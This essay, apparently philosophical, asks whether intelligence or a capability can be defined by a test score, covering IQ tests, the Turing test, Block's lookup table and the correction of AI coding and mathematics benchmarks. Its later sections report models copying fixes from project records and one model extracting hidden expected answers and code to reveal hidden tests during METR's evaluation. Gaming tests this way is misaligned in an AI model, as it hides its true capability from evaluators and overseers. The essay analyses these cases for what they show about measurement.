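In the 1980s the political scientist James Flynn drew attention to a steady rise in IQ scores, which psychologists now call the Flynn effect. The rise is easy to miss because modern IQ tests compare people with others of their own age, and publishers reset the average to 100 each time they revise a test. But when the same people take an old version and a new one, they usually score higher on the old one, because it compares them with an earlier generation that did less well. Flynn estimated that Americans had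 gained nearly 14 points between 1932 and 1978, or about three points per decade. On a test of abstract patterns, young Dutch men gained about 20 points between 1952 and 1982.

Flynn concluded in 1987 that the tests measure something only weakly linked to intelligence. If the Dutch had become as much more intelligent in thirty years as their scores suggested, the Netherlands should have had many times as many people of exceptional ability as before, and he found no sign of the surge in discoveries expected from them. Other researchers have thought that at least part of the gain was real and pointed to better nutrition or longer schooling. Greater familiarity with puzzles and multiple-choice tests may also have raised scores.

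These researchers agree that scores rose but disagree about whether intelligence did. If Boring's definition gave the whole meaning of the word, they would have nothing to disagree about, and nobody would need to look at nutrition or Dutch inventions. The definition would also give different answers depending on which norms the test used. With the publisher's latest norms, average IQ is always about 100 and intelligence never rises, but with the norms of 1932, American intelligence rose by nearly 14 points. And since people gained much more on abstract patterns than on vocabulary, each test would define a separate intelligence that rose at its own rate.

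An operationist could reply that researchers are only asking whether other things, such as school results or patents, rose along with the scores, which an operationist can ask too. That would preserve the research, but it would not explain why Flynn took the missing inventions as evidence about what the test measures. On the strict doctrine, no finding about anything else could be evidence about what the test measures.

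Boring's own provisional definition handles the Flynn effect better, because he could have treated the effect as one of the further observations that would lead psychologists to extend the definition. He had already accepted a similar revision when he wrote that the army results "correct the earlier finding" by lowering the prewar estimate of the average adult's mental age from about sixteen to about fourteen.

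Psychologists still define intelligence operationally, but they may add an abstract definition. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, recall a survey in which two dozen experts gave two dozen definitions. They define intelligence abstractly as a person's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully by perceptual and cognitive processes. Their operational definition replaces the goal with an unfamiliar standardised task that has objectively correct answers. With both definitions, they can ask whether the operational one is a good guide to the abstract one. They can also reject the score of someone who has practised the questions, even though the answers were marked in the same way.

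### A place in a network of laws

Cronbach and Meehl wanted to explain how psychologists can check a test when they have no perfect measure to compare it with. They called the quality being checked "construct validity". A construct is a property, such as anxiety or intelligence, that psychologists suppose people have and that they think affects test results. According to Cronbach and Meehl, psychologists make clear what a construct is by stating the laws in which it occurs. These laws connect it with other properties and eventually with things people can observe. Together they form a "nomological network", from the Greek word for law.

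They imagine a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find that it correlates 0.45 with friends' ratings of how tense the students are, and 0.55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt the students' thinking. It has almost no correlation with the students' social class or career aims. If the current theory of anxiety can account for this pattern and a theory of ambition cannot, psychologists have good reason to think the test measures anxiety.

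In another of their examples, a psychologist tries seven small tests, including vocabulary, arithmetic, reaction time and cutting a line in half by eye. Only the scores for vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and spotting similarities correlate with one another, so he decides that intelligence is skill in handling words. Then someone gives people a puzzle with coloured blocks, explaining it entirely in mime, and the results correlate closely with the factor common to those four tests. The psychologist has to reconsider what intelligence is, even though his original tests have not changed.

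People may first trust a test because it agrees with their judgements, and later trust it over those judgements, as they came to trust thermometers over their sense of touch. If a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that he was stupid, Cronbach and Meehl would believe the test, provided it was given correctly. They would look for another explanation for the teachers' opinion, such as his personality or study habits.

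This differs from Boring's definition because other evidence can still overrule the test, even though the teachers no longer can. Suppose that coaching raises children's scores. If their schoolwork also improves, the coaching may have improved their thinking, and the higher scores may reflect that. If only their scores improve, the test is a poor measure of what psychologists wanted to know. Flynn's argument about Dutch inventions has the same structure.

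On this view, "Does the test measure intelligence?" is an open question for two reasons. Later studies may undermine the network of laws that supports the test. That network also gives "intelligence" whatever technical meaning it has, so the meaning is vague as long as laws are missing. Cronbach and Meehl say we will know what anxiety is when we know all the laws involving it. Moore thought his question about "good" would remain open however many natural facts people learned, but each new law should make the question about intelligence easier to answer.

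Cronbach and Meehl largely admit the method's difficulties. When two tests of the same property fail to correlate as expected, the fault may lie in either test or in the theory. People who start from different networks also cannot validate a test for one another. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" only for open attacks and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, finds that few psychologists have tested their measures against such a network, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

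### Does intelligence cause the scores?

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) thought existing accounts made validity too complicated. In *The Concept of Validity*, they proposed that a test is valid for measuring a property if the property exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They argued that psychologists had focused on correlations and meanings when they should have been thinking about causes and what exists.

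For example, the date in Stockholm is a fair guide to the temperature outdoors, and laws about the seasons connect the two. But a calendar does not measure temperature, because the date would stay the same if the weather turned unusually warm. Cronbach and Meehl could also exclude the calendar, but only by requiring the laws to be causal.

In *Validity and Truth*, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh propose that a test is valid for an attribute if and only if its scores measure that attribute. This makes validity a fact about the test. Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, contrasts this with Samuel Messick's view that validity belongs to the conclusions people draw from a score.

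For a realist of this kind, "Does an IQ test measure intelligence?" is an open question in much the way that "Is water H2O?" was in 1750. The answer does not depend on how anyone defines the test, and people who understand every word of the question may get it wrong. It could also turn out that no test measures intelligence, because there is no single property to measure.

The proposal is too broad. Sleepiness exists, and sleepier people get lower IQ scores, so the proposal would wrongly count an IQ test as a test of sleepiness. A realist therefore has to say more about how the property should produce the scores, ideally by explaining what happens in someone's mind when they answer a particular question.

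For IQ tests, the usual candidate for the property is *g*, or general intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look different. Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that a single factor explains this pattern. Psychologists estimate *g* from the correlations between the tests, and it typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores.

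*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* distinguishes psychometric *g*, the statistic, from psychological *g*, a capacity that would explain why scores on different tests correlate. There is good evidence for the statistic. It helps predict people's performance at school and work, and their health, and versions of it calculated from independently designed sets of tests correlate above 0.95. A single underlying capacity would explain this agreement well, but Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that no such capacity is necessary. If each test draws on many small mental processes, and different tests share some of them, the scores will correlate anyway.

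### Boring defended

Ten years after *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom co-wrote a defence of Boring's definition. In *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014) note that psychology students learn early on that the definition is silly. They argue that it may be right after all if abilities such as memory and language help one another to develop, a theory they call mutualism.

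A simplified example shows how mutualism can produce correlations without a common cause. Suppose that everyone has a basic level of memory and a basic level of vocabulary, and that these are unrelated. As people grow up, each ability also gains half of the final level of the other:

memory = basic memory + ½ × vocabulary

vocabulary = basic vocabulary + ½ × memory

Ben has a basic level of 6 in both. Ann has 12 in memory and 6 in vocabulary. Solving the two equations for each of them gives these final levels:

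| | Basic memory | Basic vocabulary | Final memory | Final vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Ann | 12 | 6 | 20 | 16 |

Ann started ahead only in memory, but she ends up ahead in both abilities. If the basic levels vary equally across a large population, the final levels will have a correlation of 0.8. A psychologist who saw only the final scores could extract a strong general factor, although nothing in the example corresponds to it except the abilities themselves.

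If people are like this, *g* is an index, like the Dow Jones average of share prices. The average rises because share prices rise, and does not cause them to. Van der Maas and colleagues also compare *g* with general health, which has no specific gene or location in the body. They expect the search for a gene or brain area for *g* to fail for the same reason, though a component such as working memory may well depend on identifiable brain processes.

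This is compatible with Borsboom's realism, which holds that a test measures a property only if the property exists and causes the scores. Under mutualism, no general intelligence does this. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that psychologists should then speak of measuring intelligence. If psychologists insist on doing so, the word can refer only to the index, and intelligence is whatever IQ tests measure.

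The question about measurement is then closed again, but people can still ask whether the index is a good one. If *g* were a common cause, psychologists could swap one suitable subtest for another and still measure the same thing. With an index, choosing different subtests gives a different index, and van der Maas and colleagues say the choice is practical. The best test may be the one that best predicts success at school or work. If a society comes to value computational thinking more, psychologists may add it to the index. They might even count the books a person owns, if owning books helps the other abilities develop.

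In the ordinary sense of the word, a woman does not become more intelligent by inheriting her uncle's library. To answer this objection, a defender of the index has to say that he is replacing the ordinary concept with a more useful one. His proposal is then an explication, and results like this are one of its drawbacks. The index also brings back the problem of weights. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li report that Warne and Burningham recommend studying *g* because its boundaries are a matter of "statistical observation". But if *g* is an index, somebody must first decide which abilities to include, and they cannot determine from statistics which ones matter.

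Van der Maas and colleagues make these claims conditional on mutualism, or something like Thomson's theory, being true. Boring's slogan seemed to need no evidence because it was a definition. But their version depends on how mental abilities develop, and would be false if psychologists found a single capacity that explained why the scores are correlated.

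## The Turing test and the machine that only looks up answers

IQ tests compare people, and nobody doubts that people can think. The mathematician Alan Turing wanted a test for machines, whose ability to think was in doubt. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with the question "Can machines think?" and admitted that he ought to define "machine" and "think" first. But he argued that if the definitions had to follow ordinary usage, the question would have to be answered by something like a Gallup poll, which he considered absurd. Instead of defining the terms, he replaced the question with a closely related but less ambiguous one.

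Turing's remark about polls is too hasty. A survey of how people use "think" would show what they mean by the word, but not whether any machine thinks, just as a survey in 1750 would not have revealed what water is made of. Still, he did not need that argument to replace the question.

His new question was whether a machine could do well at the "imitation game". An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, whom she knows only as X and Y, and has to work out which is which. She may ask anything, such as whether X plays chess. The machine tries to make her choose wrongly, while the person tries to help her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* quotes Turing's forecast that within about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right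 after five minutes. Turing meant this figure as a prediction, though people sometimes treat it as the pass mark. He left the pass mark open, as Morris and colleagues later did for AGI.

Turing called the question "Can machines think?" "too meaningless" to deserve discussion, so he can hardly have been stating what "think" means. The test he proposed instead looks more like an explication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also credits him with a claim about evidence, that if something can hold a conversation with us, we have good grounds to suppose that it has our kind of intelligence. He did not claim that every intelligent machine would pass. Even a very intelligent machine would lose if it refused to lie when the interrogator asked whether it was a machine.

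In an essay used in edX's *24.09x Minds and Machines*, the philosopher Ned Block describes Turing's proposal as an influential behaviourist definition of intelligence. Behaviourists define mental states by dispositions, which are tendencies to respond in certain ways to certain stimuli. They can't use actual behaviour, because something may be intelligent without ever having had a chance to show it. They also have to describe the responses without using mental terms, because defining intelligence as a disposition to give *sensible* answers would explain one mental notion by another. The imitation game seems to solve this problem, since we can record which witness the interrogator picks without saying what makes an answer sensible.

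The resulting definition is that a thing is intelligent if and only if it can pass the test. Whether or not Turing held this definition, it is an instance of the schema.

### A machine with stored replies

In 1956 Claude Shannon and John McCarthy pointed out that a machine could in principle satisfy such a definition by looking up every reply in a kind of dictionary. In 1981 Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, developed this into an argument against behaviourism. His machine works roughly like this:

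1. Programmers set a maximum length for the conversation, such as an hour, and decide whom the machine will pretend to be, so that its answers will be consistent.
2. For every opening message that an interrogator could type, they write down one reply that this person might give.
3. For every message she could type next, they write another reply, and they continue until the hour is up. The result is a tree of conversations.
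4. During the test, the machine finds the branch that matches the conversation so far and sends the reply stored there.

Suppose the judge asks the machine whether it plays chess, and the stored reply is that its brother taught it. If she then asks for the brother's name, the machine finds the entry for those two questions in that order, which says "Tom". Ten minutes later, it will still call him Tom. It seems to remember its brother, but it is only looking up replies that the programmers kept consistent when they wrote the tree.

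Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence because it only matches and copies, although its programmers must have been very intelligent. He used the example to defend "psychologism", the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal information processing that produces it. On this view, one system could be intelligent and another not, even if they responded identically in every actual and possible situation. Block claimed only that some kinds of processing are not intelligent, and did not require intelligent processing to resemble a human's.

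A behaviourist might object that the machine stops replying after an hour, whereas an intelligent person could go on. But people do not live for ever, and a big enough tree could cover a hundred-year conversation.

### How big the table would be

We can estimate the size of the table from an experiment with real chatbots. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, limited each message to 300 characters, and their median five-minute game had eight messages. We assume the interrogator sends four of these. The machine's messages do not multiply the number of entries, because it has only one reply for each sequence of the interrogator's messages.

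Suppose that each of her messages is ten words long, and that at each word she has only ten plausible ways to continue. That makes 10¹⁰ possible messages. The machine needs 10¹⁰ replies to the first, 10²⁰ to the first two together, and so on:

| Messages from the interrogator | Entries needed for the last reply |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁰ |
| 4 | 10⁴⁰ |
| 8 | 10⁸⁰ |
| 11 | 10¹¹⁰ |

When Jones and Bergen repeated their experiment with fifteen-minute games, the median conversation had 22 messages. If the interrogator sent half of them, a lookup table for such a conversation would need about 10¹¹⁰ entries, or about 10³⁰ for each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

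These assumptions favor the machine, because an interrogator can also type nonsense. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators who said something strange, for instance by hitting keys at random, were among the most accurate. With 26 letters and a space, four 300-character messages can be written in 27¹²⁰⁰ ways, or about 10¹⁷¹⁸. Turing evidently did not have storage on this scale in mind. If his 10⁹ refers to binary digits, it is enough for about 2.5 million replies of 50 characters, too few to answer every possible first message.

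### What an impossible machine can prove

The size of the table doesn't save the analytic definition. If "intelligent" meant "able to pass the test", then anyone who said that Block's machine could pass but was not intelligent would be contradicting themselves, and they plainly aren't. The table's size also doesn't save the claim that intelligence was discovered to be the ability to pass, because a single possible exception refutes an identity, and there could have been a universe large enough to hold the table.

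A defender of the test might accept that the machine is intelligent, or say that our intuitions about such an enormous object are worthless. But the intuition that it is not intelligent does not depend on its size. A table that answers only the first message is clearly not intelligent, and the programmers extend it only by adding more entries of the same kind. Someone who thinks that intelligence appears at some point as the table grows should be able to explain why.

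Hanoch Ben-Yami offers a different defence of behaviourism in *Behaviorism and psychologism*. He agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but thinks we can tell this from its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. He compares the machine to a man who woos a woman by reciting poetry that somebody else whispers to him. We do not need to look inside the man's head to know that the words are not his. This may rescue behaviourism in a broad sense, but not a definition based on the test, because the interrogator sees only the messages, which would look the same whoever had composed them.

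If passing the test is only evidence of intelligence, the size of the lookup table matters a great deal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in 1985 that a machine nobody could build gives us no reason to distrust the test in practice. He thought anything that could pass under unrestricted questioning could also do indefinitely many other intelligent things.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber made this more precise in 2007. He proposed assuming only that the machine fits inside the universe, and accepting overwhelming probability in place of logical proof. A table that fits inside the universe must leave out most long conversations, and the interrogator can expose the gaps by choosing her questions unpredictably. Suppose that at each point a table covers nine out of ten of the messages she might send, and she picks one at random. The probability that it gets through 50 messages is 0.9⁵⁰,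 or about one in 200. A machine that keeps passing must therefore have a more compact way of producing its replies.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin thinks such replies miss the point. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, he says that once we know an unintelligent system could produce the behaviour, it is an open question how large such a system has to be. He adds that large language models, the systems behind current chatbots, prove that such a system can be much smaller than the universe.

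Maudlin is right that Shieber has excluded only lookup tables, and that there may be compact methods that are not intelligent either. But in his remark about language models, he assumes that they are not intelligent, and Block's example does not show that. Language models are far too small to contain a table of all the conversations they can have, so if they are not intelligent, it must be for another reason.

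### Five minutes with a language model

Jones and Bergen tested language models on 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. In each round, an interrogator chatted with a human witness and an AI system at the same time on a split screen, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as witness.

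Some of the models received a short prompt, which told them to convince the interrogator that they were human and gave them some background information. Others were also told to adopt a persona, that of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. Over 1,023 games, interrogators picked the AI system as the human this often:

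| System | Students | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if interrogators do no better than chance at finding the human. By this standard, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa both passed when given a persona. Without one, they passed among the Prolific workers but not among the students. If Turing's 70% were the threshold, GPT-4.5 would have passed overall even without a persona, since interrogators identified the human only 64% of the time. Any machine would pass if interrogators guessed at random, but these interrogators were not just guessing, since they could usually tell ELIZA from a person.

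The results, first released in March 2025, were striking because interrogators in earlier three-party tests had correctly identified older language models more than 90% of the time. Jones and Bergen then repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute games, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Interrogators took GPT-5 for the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%.

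They concluded that current systems can imitate people in short conversations, but not that this makes them intelligent. They think the test measures "humanlikeness", or more exactly, how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human being. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some interrogators judged ELIZA human because they did not think an AI would be so rude. Interrogators were especially accurate when they judged a witness human because it didn't know something. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the traits that won were not the mathematical and logical ones he thinks Turing had in mind.

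The effect of the persona prompt is the experiment's best evidence against equating the score with intelligence. GPT-4.5 scored 36% without the persona and 73% with it, and nobody would say that a paragraph about slang had doubled the model's intelligence. If the model already had the capability and the prompt only brought it out, then the lower score understated the capability, so the score can't be the capability itself.

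Jones and Bergen deny that the models won by superficial tricks alone, because each model had to seem more human than the real person beside it. But they also suggest that the human witnesses, who were not told to play a slangy teenager, might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had been. If style alone can make one person seem more human than another, it can do the same for a machine, which weakens their argument.

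### Judging machines as we judge people

In February 2026 four academics argued in *Nature* that AI systems had already earned the title of general intelligence, and not only by passing for human. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* is by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen, who is not the Bergen of the experiment. They argue roughly as follows:

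1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. This requires breadth, across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strong performance within each.
2. We decide that other people have general intelligence from their behaviour, without looking inside their heads.
3. We should judge machines by the same standard.
4. By that standard, current language models do well enough.
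5. So they have general intelligence.

To support step 4, they describe three levels of evidence, which Johnson summarises for their university. The lowest is an adequate conversation of the kind Turing imagined. The next includes gold-medal results in olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They say that language models have reached the first two levels, and that demanding the third would be unfair because few people reach it.

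The argument does not depend on defining general intelligence by a score. The four say there is no sharp line and no single test is decisive. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) quotes them as working from cases "rather than stipulating a definition". They treat behaviour as evidence of intelligence, so the mere possibility of Block's machine does not refute them.

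Maudlin has a better objection to step 3. He accepts that we infer intelligence from behaviour in both cases, but says that a good inference uses everything we know. In a shop, we can tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a plant. If we learned that many people had been working hard to make convincing imitations, a glance would no longer be enough. Similarly, we know that another person has a human brain and went to school, and that engineers built the language model from an enormous amount of human writing. We can therefore apply the same rules of evidence to both and still reach different conclusions from the same behaviour.

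This seems right, but it shows only that we need more evidence from the machine. Some amount could still be enough. Maudlin goes further. When another commenter asked whether good enough results alone could ever persuade him, he said no, citing the look-up table as proof. But the table proves only that good results do not *guarantee* intelligence. They might still make it very probable, especially if we also know that the system is too small to be a table.

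The four also have to say which tasks count. Some critics say that a system without a body cannot have general intelligence. The four call this an anthropocentric bias, since we would consider a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio. Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, finds this reply puzzling because the four explained general intelligence by what human beings can do. They could answer that moving one's limbs is not a *cognitive* task, but then their definition depends heavily on what "cognitive" means.

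A similar problem arises with their reply to the objection that language models need far more examples than children do. The four answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays just as well as one who took a single year. This reply works if intelligence is what a system can do now, but not against ARC Prize, which defines AGI partly by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the four slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", which matters if the two terms set different requirements.

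### Gold, pyrite and stage magic

The philosopher Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, treats step 1 as a definition and finds three faults in it. It is circular if "cognitive" tasks are simply those that require intelligence. It is also too broad. A miner who defines gold as a yellow metal cannot use that definition to prove he has found gold, because pyrite would satisfy it too. Likewise, defining intelligence by what a system can do fails to separate intelligence from a good imitation. Finally, the definition describes the effects of intelligence rather than its essence. Feser thinks the essence is the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. Mathematics and science follow from this ability, much as water is clear and liquid because of its composition.

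The charge of circularity is partly right. If "cognitive" means "requiring intelligence", then it is a closed question whether a system that does every cognitive task is intelligent. But the dispute then shifts to the word "cognitive", because it is an open question whether a pocket calculator does a cognitive task when it multiplies or only produces the same answer as someone who does. The four could avoid this by listing the tasks, but then they would need to justify their choice.

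The comparison with pyrite works against the claim that "intelligence" means a kind of behaviour, but less well against the claim that behaviour is evidence of intelligence. Gold is about 19 times as dense as water and pyrite only about 5 times, so a miner can tell them apart by weighing them, without defining gold or knowing what it is made of. The four could likewise tell intelligence from imitation if they could name tasks that an intelligent system can do and an imitation can't.

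Feser thinks no such test is needed, because we already know that AI systems only imitate intelligence. He compares them to stage magicians. We know that Penn and Teller are not performing real magic, however good the show, because sleight of hand is not the kind of method that could produce it. He says computers respond only to the physical properties of symbols and not to their meanings, so more data may make the imitation more convincing but will never produce understanding.

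Here Feser assumes what he needs to show. Everyone agrees that sleight of hand could not be real magic, but people disagree about whether a computation could be real thought. The fact that engineers designed the systems to produce humanlike answers doesn't settle the matter either. People make both glass imitations and laboratory diamonds to resemble mined diamonds, yet the laboratory diamonds are real diamonds. Each neuron in a brain seems to respond only to physical and chemical signals, and people still understand meanings. Feser can reply that human understanding is more than the activity of neurons, but that is a controversial thesis about the mind, not the "simple and straightforward conceptual point" he says he is making.

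The two sides also mean different things by an imitation. One meaning is a system that repeats stored answers, which we can expose by setting problems that nobody had solved when its developers trained it. A new olympiad problem is therefore better evidence than an old exam question. The other meaning is a system that does everything an intelligent one does but understands nothing. Such a system will solve the new problem too, so we can never distinguish it from an intelligent one by its score.

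## Coding and mathematics benchmarks whose scores were corrected

In 2026 evaluators withdrew or revised several well-known programming and mathematics scores because they thought the scores were inaccurate measures of what the models could do. People who test AI systems in these fields usually ask what a system can do and leave aside whether it understands anything. Ability seems easier to define by a score than understanding does, since being able to fix software bugs is perhaps just doing well on a benchmark of software bugs. The evaluators who corrected the scores nevertheless treated a model's ability as something its score could get wrong.

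Their practice suggests an argument against defining a capability by a score:

1. Suppose that having a capability means, by definition, reaching a certain score on benchmark *B*.
2. Then a score that somebody gets by following *B*'s procedure cannot be too high or too low for the capability.
3. Evaluators sometimes judge that such a score is too high or too low, and correct it.
4. They are sometimes right.
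5. So the definition is false.

We can call this the argument from correction. It requires cases in which the procedure itself was at fault. If a computer crashes halfway through a test, nobody has followed the procedure, so a defender of the definition can reject the score too. The argument also requires step 4, because evaluators could all be confused about what they are doing, and whether they are depends on their reasons.

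### Correct fixes that failed the tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how it works. The model receives a description of a bug or missing feature, along with the code as it stood before a human programmer dealt with it, and has to change the code. The model solves the problem only if its code passes every test in a set it has not seen. The original code failed some of these tests and passed the others.

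OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by asking engineers to remove faulty problems from an older set. By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the problems were the cause, OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems.

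In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. In one problem, a tool that draws diagrams of programs ignores Python's type hints, which are notes about what kind of data a variable holds. The human programmer's fix included a function called "get_annotation", which the tests import by name. The description given to the model never mentions that name, so a model that repairs the tool in another way fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the description did not mention. One human fix to a mathematics library dealt with three separate issues, and the tests cover all three, but the description covers only one. Another 5.1% of the problems had miscellaneous faults.

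About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%, not far above the best model's 80.9%. OpenAI was bound to find mainly faults that lower scores, since it looked at problems that a model kept failing. But its examples are convincing, because anyone who reads Python can check that a fix with a different function name does what the description asks. In such cases, the model has a capability that its score doesn't reflect.

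### Passing without solving the problem

OpenAI also found scores that were too high. Its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one problem required a parameter, "edit_only", that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included a detail from the release notes, that this parameter might have been added around version 4.1 of the software.

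To find out how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 15 turns per problem. For some problems, all three reproduced the human programmer's fix or the exact wording of the description, so they must have seen this material in training. A test that requires a name nobody could guess is close to a test of memory. Once a model has solved all the sound problems on such a benchmark, a further rise in its score is reason to suspect it has seen the answers.

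OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI retracted its recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, had found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by human engineers had found 249. Many had the same faults as tasks in the earlier benchmark. Others had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers thought this was the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents thought so in 4.1%.

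The best model's pass rate of 80.3% means it passed about 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones, or at least 105 on the engineers' count. Lenient tests cannot explain all of these passes, because they were the main fault in only about 30 tasks on the agents' count and 69 on the engineers'. The other passes must have been on tasks whose tests or instructions were unfair to someone working from the description, and the model may have passed those by guessing well or because it already had the answers.

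There is some evidence that models had access to answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. According to the software vendor Hyrax (2026), a study by the code-editor company Cursor found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix from these records or from the web in 63% of its successful attempts. When Cursor blocked both routes, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

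If the model had been unable to solve any of the problems whose answers it had looked up, its score should have fallen to about 32%, so it could apparently solve most of them unaided. Cursor sells a competing model and Hyrax's account is second-hand, so the exact figures deserve some caution. But the example shows that a copied answer is no evidence either way about whether the model could have found the answer itself.

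*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an examination of ten benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. In one benchmark, agents that took no action passed 38% of the tasks about booking flights. An agent that does nothing is easy to build, unlike Block's machine, which would need an impossibly large table to converse without intelligence.

### A mathematics test with a new key

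FrontierMath is a benchmark of original mathematics problems that would each typically take a researcher in the field several hours. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, and gets one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise. In May 2026 Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the benchmark, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

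Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that all scores rose, though the ranking of the models stayed broadly similar.

FrontierMath had the same fault as the misprinted IQ key we imagined earlier. Where the stored answer to a problem was wrong, a model that solved the problem correctly lost the point. Epoch later raised these models' scores, though the models had not changed. If the first version of FrontierMath had defined mathematical ability, none of them could have deserved a higher score.

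The ranking hardly changed, so the old version worked nearly as well for finding out which model was best at mathematics. The errors matter much more to anyone who defines a capability by a threshold *t*, because a model can score below *t* on one version and above it on the other.

### Three time horizons for one model

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reports results as a "50% time horizon", which is the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In a note published earlier in the year (METR, 2026), one of the method's main authors warned that a ten-hour time horizon is often misread to mean that a model can work alone for ten hours. It measures the human labour in the task, not the time the model spends on it.

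METR (2026) had already revised these tasks in January, when it removed 15 and updated 53 others, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring was wrong, or a model could easily get credit without doing the work.

GPT-5.6 Sol still found ways to cheat, and METR detected this more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same way. By "cheating" METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate versions of its work that contained code to reveal the hidden tests. The model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts such attempts:

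| How cheating counts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 under the usual rule, which counts cheating as failure. If cheating counts as success, GPT-5.6 Sol can do tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks.

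Each rule has a drawback. Counting a cheat as a failure ignores the possibility that the model could solve the task honestly, as Claude Opus 4.8 apparently could in Cursor's study. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Leaving it out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the upper limit is so high, at 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

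METR did not accept any of the three as a robust measurement of what the model can do. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing models. OpenAI supplied those results and had the right to review METR's post before publication, which is a reason to treat METR's own estimate with some care, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. But the argument from correction requires only that METR followed its standard procedure, got 11.3 hours, and reasonably declined to take that as the model's capability.

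### What a system would do if it tried

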